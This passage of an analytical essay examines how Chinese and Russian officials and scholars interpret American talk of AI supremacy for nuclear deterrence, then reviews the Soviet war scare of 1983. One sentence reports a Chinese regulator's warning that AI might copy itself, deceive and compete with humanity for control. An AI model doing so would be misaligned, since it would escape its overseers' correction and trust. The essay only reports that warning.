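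Some of this evidence is weak. The B-21 may be able to fly without a pilot, and Ding and Jiang conclude that nobody can rule out an unmanned nuclear attack, but they do not show that anyone has planned one. They also cite a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut the time for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That is shorter than the Academy of Military Science's 90 seconds, but Ding and Jiang do not say that the decision concerned nuclear weapons.

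### Which American words they believe

Ding and Jiang quote American officials on military uses of AI, but not on AGI. They cite John Hyten, who in 2018 led Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Hyten said AI would have an important role in the next generation of nuclear command systems. They also cite Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, who flew in an F-16 controlled by AI in 2024 and said AI was capable of deciding whether to launch weapons in war.

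The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's official statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. Ding and Jiang argue that commanders short of time will end up relying on the machine's judgement anyway. They cite reports that Israeli operators approved nearly everything that Lavender, an AI targeting system, recommended in Gaza.

This resembles the pattern Yarhi-Milo found, in which people who distrust an adversary believe its alarming signals and explain away its friendly ones. But Ding and Jiang's reason for doubt applies even if American officials are honest, because officials may sincerely promise to keep a human in charge and still build a system whose advice nobody has time to question.

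Ding and Jiang also cite Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma for the ideas that offensive intentions provoke strong reactions and that a state seeking stability should make its defensive purpose clear. Their description of the threat quotes nothing from Aschenbrenner, Amodei or the congressional commission that had called for a race to AGI, although an American declaration of AI supremacy would clearly have supported their argument. They mention OpenAI only to show that companies have become too important for governments to control the technology alone.

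Timing may explain part of this omission. Aschenbrenner's essays had been out for only nine months when the article appeared, and scholars often finish journal articles long before publication. The White House's *Winning the Race* and Hegseth's order to accelerate American military AI dominance came after the article.

Liu and Li (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, paid more attention to official documents. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of AI in American military strategy, they wrote that the United States had issued a series of strategies and plans for military AI in order to win its competition with other great powers. They expected AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and its origins are hard to trace. They worried about AI's effects on deterrence in general, and did not predict that the United States would use it to disarm China.

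Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, takes a milder view of American talk about rivalry. In an essay for CISS, Xiao wrote that treating China entirely as a strategic rival in AI may help build political consensus inside the United States. This comes close to reading the language as a message to voters rather than a reliable sign of American aims. Xiao still thought it harmful because it could leave less room to cooperate on shared dangers, including joint work on testing AI systems and handling accidents.

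### How widely do Chinese experts share the alarm?

Jingdong Yuan surveyed Chinese writing on military AI for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in May 2026. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) lists fears much like those in Buckley's review. AI could help an enemy track mobile launchers, leave less time for decisions and expose command systems to attack. Because outsiders cannot see how an AI system reaches its conclusions, neither side could reliably predict what the other's system would recommend in a crisis.

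Yuan nevertheless finds general confidence that strategic stability can survive. Nuclear states have so far made only limited use of AI, and they protect their missiles by hardening them, hiding them and keeping duplicates. Chinese experts also broadly agree that nuclear-armed states show no clear sign of intending to apply AI or autonomous systems to the weapons themselves. The experts expect AI to have more effect on the surrounding systems, such as early warning and missile defence.

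Chinese authors seem more anxious in Buckley's review, probably partly because they were asking different questions. A researcher can believe that China's missiles are safe from today's AI and still warn that a future American system might find them.

These accounts are also not fully independent, so treating each as separate evidence of Chinese alarm would count some evidence twice. Yuan cites the article by Ding and Jiang for the claim that American surveillance could expose China's land and sea launch sites. China Brief relies on the same article when it reports that Chinese analysts see American AI in nuclear command systems as a threat to China's second strike. Yuan also writes that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis and drive an arms race, but the footnote for that claim contains only the placeholder "Chinese sources here".

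### Chinese doubts about superintelligence

Some Chinese writers, such as the political economist Di Dongsheng, regard American talk of superintelligence as a costly delusion. Anyone who believes this has little reason to fear that AGI will disarm China, and may even be pleased to see Americans spend so much on it. Aschenbrenner's claims would not alarm such a reader, because the third link in the chain requires a rival to think the aim feasible.

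Many engineers in China's leading laboratories are also unworried, though for a different reason. Some told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI is still too immature to threaten humanity's survival, and that they trail American laboratories by months or more. As Mint reported, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that Americans may see more dangerous behaviour because their systems are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of studying AI's effects on society. If she is right, Chinese engineers could become more worried as their systems catch up.

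Chinese regulators take the possibility of very powerful AI more seriously. In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, the national cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 edition, published on 14 September, it added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. But the regulator was worried about losing control of AI, which is a different fear from being at the mercy of an American government that controls it.

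Chinese officials reacted more urgently to an American product than to any of these theories. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws in software automatically, they were alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it. They could recognize the threat to Chinese computer networks without believing in superintelligence. Z.AI claimed in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos.

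### Words about AGI, or sensors and missile defence?

The Chinese texts described here that warn of a threat to China's nuclear forces cite surveillance, command systems, precision weapons, chips and missile defence. None cites an American prediction that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence. After Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to American calls to slow AI, but he said nothing about China's deterrent.

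American statements matter to Chinese analysts when the speaker has authority over nuclear forces. Ding and Jiang quoted Hyten, and udn reports that China's missile force closely watches Strategic Command, which has said it wants to use AI to make better decisions. A Chinese planner can learn far more from such a statement than from a company head's forecast, because Strategic Command will be the one using the AI.

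This is only weak evidence that AGI declarations have had no effect, because the texts are few and Chinese intelligence agencies do not publish their assessments. Chinese scholars may also omit the declarations because they already take American ambition for granted. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a declaration raised a rival's estimated probability of aggression from 20 percent to 27 percent. If the rival had started at 90 percent, the same declaration would have raised it only to about 93 percent, a change that a scholar might not think worth mentioning.

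Drawing partly on 2018 work by two Tsinghua scholars, Yuan writes that major powers will pursue the means to find and destroy each other's nuclear forces even if none intends to strike first, because each distrusts the others, is uncertain of their intentions and suspects that an opponent will use AI to gain an advantage. This explanation of the arms race does not depend on declared goals. China is pursuing some of these means itself. Yuan quotes a study by American researchers which found that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual goal of tracking American submarines around the world.

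Hegseth's memo of January 2026 is an order from the head of the Pentagon and uses the word "dominance", so it is a better test than anything Aschenbrenner or Amodei wrote of whether Chinese strategists connect American declarations to their nuclear fears. If Chinese military researchers began to cite the memo as a reason to doubt that their missiles would survive, they would be making a connection that Ding and Jiang did not.

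## How does Russia read American aims?

Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's and a much weaker AI industry. The two countries hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, while China has a little over 600 warheads, according to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) by Spain's public broadcaster RTVE. Even Vladimir Putin concedes that some countries spend far more on AI than Russia does, the Moscow business daily Vedomosti (2026) reported. UA.News' *The Russian State Duma called for preparations for war using AI* adds that Russian companies are increasingly switching to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. UA.News is Ukrainian and has reason to dwell on Russian weakness, but its report is consistent with Putin's admission.

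Russian officials have also long feared that an enemy could disarm Russia without using nuclear weapons, by combining accurate conventional missiles, cyberattacks and missile defences.

A rough calculation shows how well Russia's arsenal might survive such an attack. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If an attacker destroyed 95 percent of a force that size and its defences stopped 80 percent of the remaining warheads, 15 or 16 would get through on average, compared with half a warhead for the state with 50 launchers in the earlier example. If the attacker destroyed 99 percent instead, the average would fall to about three, so Russian planners who assume the worst can still find reasons to worry.

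### The 2024 nuclear doctrine

Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), on 19 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's English text commits the government to being able to inflict "assured unacceptable damage" on a potential adversary under any circumstances, and lists ten dangers that nuclear deterrence should neutralise.

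Four of them concern weapons: an adversary's nuclear, chemical or biological arms; its missile defences, medium-range missiles, precision conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat vehicles and directed-energy weapons; its anti-satellite and strike systems in space; and nuclear weapons based in countries that have none of their own. Another four concern pressure near Russia's borders, namely military build-ups, expanding alliances, large exercises and attempts to cut off part of Russian territory. The last two are attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities and the uncontrolled spread of weapons of mass destruction.

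Russia's nuclear doctrine does not mention AI, AGI or cyberattacks, but one of its five conditions for using nuclear weapons could cover attacks that involve them. Russia may consider nuclear use if an adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". This condition depends on an attack's effect rather than its method, so an AI-assisted attack on Russia's command network could meet it, as could an ordinary missile.

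The Belfer Center compared the doctrine with its 2020 predecessor and found that the list of dangers had grown from six to ten. The drafters left AI out even as they expanded the list. That omission is weak evidence of Russian views today, because the drafters finished before *Winning the Race* and Hegseth's memo appeared.

The drafters of Russia's revised nuclear doctrine had a more immediate concern in Ukraine. They added a rule that Russia will treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. According to the Belfer Center, Putin had proposed this in September 2024 to dissuade Western governments from giving Ukraine military aid. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs, likewise calls the document an attempt to intimidate NATO countries.

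Russian specialists also discussed the doctrine when the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, questioned three of them, including Pyotr Topychkanov and Dmitry Stefanovich of IMEMO, a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The council asked how the new text differed from the old one, but did not ask how AGI might affect Russia's missiles. Researchers at IMEMO or at the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that studies nuclear non-proliferation, may see American AI differently from the government, so the official texts do not show what they think.

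### What Russian officials say about AI

Putin and his Security Council discussed AI for national security and defence in December 2025, according to the OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents. The summary describes strategic planning but does not include any Russian view of American intentions.

Putin also discussed AI on 1 October 2026 at the annual meeting of the Valdai discussion club, where Russian leaders meet foreign experts. The state news agency Prime (2026) quoted him as saying that AI had already made decisions on its own in civilian and military settings, and that algorithms would take on more responsibility. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported that he recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and asked what would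 have happened if an AI had made the decision. He was warning about machines in any country's nuclear forces, including Russia's, and was not accusing the United States of planning to use AI to disarm Russia.

In remarks on military AI reported by UA.News, Alexander Sidyakin, who chairs the digital development committee in the lower house of parliament, predicted that people would play a minimal part in the next war. He also urged Russia to build its own technology and depend less on foreign systems.

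Two Foreign Ministry officials addressed superintelligence directly, three days apart. On 9 October 2026 the spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, played down predictions of doom, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). She said that nothing terrible or irreversible had happened and that people were learning to cope with problems such as deepfakes. She was more worried about forces that want a society that allows only one opinion.

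On 12 October Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, said Moscow was concerned about the American government's decision to call AI "super intelligence". According to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he linked the new name to an American strategy of strengthening technological dominance, or winning "the AI race". This is the clearest case of a Russian official treating American language about AI as evidence of American aims. But Sputnik's summary of his remarks contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

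Zakharova and Alimov may not disagree, since a Russian official can doubt that superintelligence will bring catastrophe and still take the American name for it as a sign of ambition. But Zakharova was responding to predictions of disaster, so her calm does not show whether the ministry thinks a decisive American lead is possible.

Putin came closer to addressing that question on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a large conference in Moscow. He said people had once believed that the leading country in AI would become the "ruler of the world", a phrase that recalled his own remark to schoolchildren in 2017. According to *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the state news agency TASS, he now said that even the newest AI does not guarantee technological superiority or sustainable development. He proposed extending Russia's national AI strategy to 2036 and promised to keep developing "sovereign" models, meaning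 ones Russia controls.

On that occasion, Putin feared dependence. He warned that "a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether", or that foreigners could secretly use the software for their own ends. He also objected that models trained on foreign values pass those values on to millions of people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly* reports an earlier version of this cultural complaint, in which he worried that an algorithm could tell a machine that Russian culture and science simply do not exist. Even when he connected AI with nuclear technology, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, he was talking about power stations for data centres.

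Russia is also looking for American partners. According to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, said at the same conference that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects, including data centres. Dmitriev's job is to attract investors, so he has reason to exaggerate their interest. But his government would probably be less eager for such projects if it saw American AI mainly as a means of disarming Russia.

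### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections and data exchanges had already stopped after Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, but in January Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches of the limits.

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. The Russian Foreign Ministry declared in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that neither side was bound any longer. It blamed the treaty's decline on the Biden administration's hostility and on American missile defence, and did not mention AI.

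*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes what each government wanted next. Trump asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, prioritized counting all Russian nuclear weapons, including new types and short-range ones, and dealing with China's growing arsenal. He also noted that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military talks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

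Little came of this in the following months. On 1 October Putin said Russia was ready to return to arms control talks, but on 20 October his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue with Washington, according to Vedomosti.

Then, on 19 November, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their four-point declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

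The next day, Ryabkov came closest to connecting AI with future limits. He told the news agency Interfax (2026) that nobody could consider nuclear risks apart from everything else that affects strategic stability, and that it would be rash to look only at nuclear weapons while new military technologies kept appearing. Those technologies could include AI, hypersonic missiles and space weapons, but he named none of them. He added that Russia had made the same point for many years, so the demand did not begin with American talk of AI supremacy.

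No American or Russian proposal in these exchanges linked AI to new limits on nuclear weapons. American officials wanted the talks to cover more kinds of nuclear weapons and include China, while Russian officials wanted them to also cover non-nuclear technology.

### Confidence or compensation?

Russia's strong nuclear arsenal and weak AI industry suggest two readings of its behaviour. On the confidence reading, Russian leaders discount American claims about AI because Russia has too many warheads for anyone to destroy them all. On the compensation reading, they rely more heavily on nuclear weapons because they cannot keep up in AI. Little of the official evidence in the table deals with superintelligence.

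| Russian text or statement | AGI or superintelligence | Military AI | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear doctrine, November 2024 | No | Not named, though unmanned weapons are | Precision weapons, missile defence, space weapons, NATO |
| Foreign Ministry on New START, February 2026 | No | No | Missile defence |
| Putin at Valdai, October 2026 | Not reported | Yes, in general | NATO's greater numbers |
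| Zakharova, October 2026 | Yes, played down | Not reported | Pressure towards a single opinion |
| Alimov, October 2026 | Yes, as an American term | Not reported | American technological dominance |
| Ryabkov, November 2026 | No | "New military technologies" | Everything that affects strategic stability |
| Putin at AI Journey, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Dependence on foreign software and values |

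Putin's offer to keep the New START limits supports the confidence reading better than any speech about AI. A government that expected American AI to threaten its missiles soon would be reluctant to limit the number it deployed. Putin made the offer two months after the White House published *Winning the Race*, and Lavrov repeated its substance a month after Hegseth's memo.

But the offer would also have stopped the United States from deploying its reserve warheads, which is reason enough to make it. The limits also would not have restrained every Russian programme. Starchak (2026) noted in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that Putin often boasts about the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and Poseidon torpedo, and both are among the "novel" systems that DiNanno wanted a future agreement to cover.

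Putin's claim that advanced AI no longer guarantees superiority is weaker evidence. The leader of a country that has fallen behind in AI would want to say this whether or not he believed it. Neither he nor Zakharova gave Russia's nuclear arsenal as a reason. Russian officials may appear calm because of their missiles, because they doubt the technology, or because they do not want to reveal a weakness.

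Good evidence supports the compensation reading as long as the weakness is conventional. At Valdai, Putin said that a potential enemy had twice Russia's numbers, so Russia would have to answer a direct attack with special weapons that no other country has. If the enemy attacked Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, the question of using every weapon Russia possesses would arise "inevitably and immediately", RIA Novosti (2026) reported. PISM similarly concluded that the 2024 doctrine reflected the weakening of Russia's conventional forces.

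None of this evidence connects the nuclear build-up to AI. Putin called developing Russia's nuclear forces an "absolute priority" in February 2026, soon after New START expired. Arab News' *Putin says developing Russia’s nuclear forces ‘absolute priority’* (2026) quotes him saying it "remains" one, which suggests the policy already existed.

The two readings are also compatible, since Russian leaders could trust their nuclear arsenal to survive and still rely on it more because their other forces are weak. AI might then affect Russian nuclear policy without any official mentioning it. If Hegseth's "AI-first" force made American conventional weapons much more effective, Russia would have more reason to threaten nuclear use early in a war, even if AI never helped the United States find a Russian submarine.

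## What does the Soviet war scare of 1983 show?

In the early 1980s, some Soviet leaders feared that the United States was gaining military superiority and might use it for a nuclear first strike. Historians call this the war scare of 1983. They can study it through secret papers as well as speeches, but outsiders don't yet have such papers on Chinese and Russian reactions to American AI. Even with these papers, historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were and how close war came.

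### Operation RYaN

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers in March 1981 that they must not miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated this in May, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the audience. The effort to detect such preparations became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, found both speeches in the KGB's Ukrainian archive.

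Andropov feared American superiority as well as a sudden attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, East Germany's security minister, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. He thought they wanted superiority so that they could put the Soviet Union in check and then declare "checkmate" without fighting. "Maybe I am wrong," he added. Advocates of AI supremacy now call this kind of superiority decisive advantage.

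The KGB also had a computer model that was meant to warn Moscow if the balance of power became dangerous. The main description comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic facts and set American power at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had tied any war plan to the model.

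An index like this can fall even if a country's nuclear weapons have become no easier to destroy. If the Soviet Union started at 60 and its power stayed constant while American power grew by 4 percent a year, the Soviet score would drop to 45 after about seven years and to 40 after about ten.

But Soviet planners also had military reasons to worry. Only 15 to 18 percent of their missile submarines were normally on patrol or on the way there, and their bombers would have needed hours or days to prepare. The board estimated that after a surprise American attack, Soviet forces could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads the planners thought necessary. That is roughly 1,500 warheads, far more than most deterrence theorists would consider sufficient, but the planners judged their forces by their own war plans.

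### How honest reports could add up to a false alarm

On 17 February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its foreign stations a list of 20 tasks for detecting preparations for an attack. The stations had to report on some of them at least every two weeks. Officers were to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, a 2020 article by the historian Simon Miles based largely on East European archives, describes other signs the KGB considered, such as full parking lots at government offices, officials leaving dinners abruptly, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to move their collections.

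Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how many false alarms such a rule could produce. Suppose each of the 20 tasks had a 5 percent chance per fortnight of turning up something odd for an innocent reason, such as a blood drive or a late budget meeting, and that these chances were independent across tasks and stations. One station would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one such sign in a fortnight. Ten stations would together send Moscow an average of ten signs a fortnight, and a fortnight with no signs would occur about once in a thousand years.

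Every one of those reports could be accurate. Without the rule, an officer who knew about the blood drive could have left it out. The people reading the reports in Moscow had not seen the parking lot or the blood bank themselves, and if they responded to many warnings by demanding more, officers would send more.

Some intelligence officials saw the danger. After talks with the KGB in 1984, Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, wrote about the problem of false indicators and asked for constant checks on whether a development was really a crisis. Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

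### The events of 1983

On 8 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians. Andropov, who had become Soviet leader the previous November, called Reagan insane and a liar, according to the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997). On 23 March Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to develop a shield of ground- and space-based lasers against missiles. Andropov replied four days later by accusing Reagan of "inventing new plans on how to unleash a nuclear war in the best way", according to a CIA article on the scare.

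That spring, three American aircraft carrier groups with 40 ships practised all-out war against Soviet forces in the Pacific. Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over Zeleny, an island with a Soviet military site. In response, Andropov ordered his forces to shoot to kill if any aircraft crossed into Soviet territory again.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The plane had strayed off course on its way from New York to Seoul. According to a declassified American intelligence history quoted by the National Security Archive, Soviet controllers thought they were tracking a spy plane and, after the spring flights, could not imagine letting another intruder through. Andropov blamed the United States and said recent events had dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration's policy might improve.

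Early on 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, immediately judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. The system would have given at most 25 minutes' warning of a real attack.

Meanwhile NATO was preparing to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The United States gave their range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists believed it was 2,500. They calculated that the missiles would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. In October Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the missiles were weapons for a "decapitation strike", meaning an attack on the leadership.

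Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons, followed from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a much larger series called Autumn Forge. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes several features that might have alarmed Soviet observers. The wider series included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. In Able Archer, NATO practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

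The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier exercises. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise American readiness. The Advisory Board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what the Soviet moves might mean.

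### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack in November?

Gordievsky is the original source for the claim that Able Archer nearly caused a war. He said he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases, and concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to war had begun. Miles found no copy of the telegram in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember one. The historian Mark Kramer suggests that KGB sources passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. Many later books repeat Gordievsky's account, so the number of books making the claim adds little evidence for it.

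The Advisory Board had much more evidence. It read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and used intercepted Soviet communications. Jones and colleagues quote its conclusion that there was "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and that some of their forces seemed to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack. Elsewhere the board was more cautious, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack under cover of the exercise and admitting that it could not easily tell how deep this concern was.

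The sceptics rely mainly on documents and witnesses from the Soviet side. East German and Czechoslovak military reports correctly describe Able Archer as a rehearsal, and a Stasi spy inside NATO headquarters reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A Soviet General Staff officer recalled that Soviet forces monitored an hourly signal on NATO's nuclear command network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mostly domestic matters. At the second meeting, it decided not to shoot down foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace, which would have been strange if its members had just feared a surprise attack.

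Miles also points out that the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. A government that feared a real strike would have had the most reason to stay on alert then. But the flight suspension that the Advisory Board reported lasted until the 10th, so the two accounts do not fully agree.

Miles draws a similar conclusion from Petrov's case, arguing that officers who lived in fear of a surprise attack would have challenged Petrov's quick dismissal of the alarm. But they may have feared an attack and still accepted his judgment because they distrusted the satellites, which were only a year old.

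The two sides disagree about RYaN as well. Miles describes it as an unfinished research project in 1983 and says nobody would have trusted it as grounds for war. The KGB did not finalize its list of 292 indicators until 1986. The Advisory Board described a working computer model that produced a monthly report for the Politburo. Both could be partly right if the KGB was using one version of the model while designing a better one. Miles has better evidence about the indicators because he cites Warsaw Pact documents, while much of the board's account of the computer model probably came from Gordievsky.

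Some witnesses gave testimony that supports both sides. Viktor Yesin, a senior missile officer, said his forces went on combat alert although they knew that NATO was conducting an exercise. Miles quotes this as evidence of calm. In the longer version published by the National Security Archive, Yesin added that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, denied that he had felt an immediate threat of war, but said he had believed that the United States was pressing for "world supremacy" and that this could lead it to start a war.

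Historians have to be careful when Soviet witnesses say they don't remember Able Archer. Soviet officials generally knew the whole series of manoeuvres as Autumn Forge, so one who didn't recognise the name Able Archer might still have worried about what NATO was doing that autumn. Akhromeyev, for example, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

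Andropov was too ill to attend the Politburo and governed from a hospital bed, so the absence of discussion there is not decisive either. Miles replies that Andropov's security staff recalled no emergency visits to the hospital, and that the Politburo met without him after the airliner disaster. The sceptics have the better case on whether top leaders expected an attack in November. Even the National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. But the sceptics do not show that the wider fear of American superiority was fake, and Miles does not claim it was.

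### Propaganda or fear?

Soon after the exercise, in December 1983, the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a clash in the near future, according to an analysis published by the National Security Archive. Two American intelligence estimates in May and August 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders perceived no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, their principal author, later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

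Some evidence suggests that Soviet warnings of war were more than propaganda, although the government had a motive to frighten West Europeans because it wanted them to reject the new missiles. On 19 November 1983 Ustinov wrote in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. The article alone is weak evidence of real fear, because West Germany's parliament was about to vote on the missiles. But a confidential Soviet military journal, which was not meant for the West German public, repeated his warning in February 1984.

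The Advisory Board objected that the agencies had settled on a single conclusion when they knew too little. It wanted analysts to weigh each possible explanation by how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the Soviet alarm was propaganda, that ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm, and that responding carefully to fake fear would do 5. Dismissing the alarm would then do 10 units of harm on average, while taking it seriously would do 4.5. So even analysts who were nearly sure the alarm was propaganda would have had reason to check how American exercises looked from Moscow.

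### Words, weapons and Soviet habits of mind

Most Soviet precautions came before the March speeches, so the speeches cannot have started the scare. The Soviet navy began shortening the time its submarines needed to launch missiles in 1980, when Jimmy Carter was still president. In a document from October of that year, Soviet military intelligence interpreted Carter's new nuclear directive as preparation for a sudden first strike. Andropov gave the RYaN speeches in 1981, and the KGB sent its list of tasks abroad 19 days before Reagan's "evil empire" speech. Miles notes that even in 1985, Soviet experts on America thought American policy would have been the same if Carter had won a second term.

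The American statements that mattered to Andropov as evidence were about fighting a nuclear war. In January 1983 he told Warsaw Pact leaders that the Reagan administration did not hide the purpose of its new missiles. He cited American doctrines of "limited" nuclear war and claims that a country could survive and win a long one. He then said it was hard to tell blackmail from a real readiness "to take the final step". He considered the statements and the missiles together, and either alone would probably have alarmed him less.

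SDI is the clearest case of a speech causing concern before any weapon existed. Reagan wrote in his diary that the shield might take 20 years or more to develop. Warsaw Pact officials still feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and that the shield would then stop the rest. The United States was already preparing to field the missiles, which made this scenario easier to believe. But the fear was about the future, and nothing suggests that it caused the alert in November.

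Military activity had more immediate effects than speeches did. The mock bombing run near Zeleny led to Andropov's order to shoot, and probably made Soviet commanders quicker to fire on the Korean airliner. This is the best-supported link in the episode between an American action and a dangerous Soviet response.

Soviet leaders also had their own reasons for fear. Many had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. They had learned from communist doctrine that capitalist states were aggressive, and their military doctrine stressed the advantage of striking first. They had used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, so they found it natural to suspect NATO of doing the same. A friendlier American president would not have removed these fears, though he might have done less to reinforce them.

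### Why did Reagan change his tone?

In a televised address on 16 January 1984, Reagan spoke very differently, calling for dialogue with the Soviet Union and stressing the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. He imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain together and finding they had much in common.

Some historians attribute this change to Able Archer, and the timing gives them some support. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody in America intended to attack them. He wanted to set up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. In his memoirs, he recalled realising that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

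But the diary entry does not mention the exercise. According to Jones and colleagues, neither did the president's daily intelligence briefing while the exercise was under way. In March 1984, Reagan was still asking his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just producing propaganda. The CIA memorandum on the war scare that he called "really scary" dates from that June, five months after the speech.

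Other influences had reached Reagan earlier. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". In December, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, circulated an American academic's report of widespread fear in Moscow. Reagan had also called for nuclear weapons reductions in the evil empire speech, and by 1984 he was running for re-election. The evidence therefore suggests that a general awareness of Soviet fear influenced him, and that Able Archer contributed at most a small part of that awareness.

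Reagan's friendlier tone did not quickly calm the KGB. In September 1984 its chairman told officers that their most important task was still to avoid missing a real threat of nuclear attack, and RYaN continued until 1991. The Pershing II deployments and SDI had gone ahead, and Soviet officials had more reason to focus on those than on Reagan's words.

### From missile shields to AI

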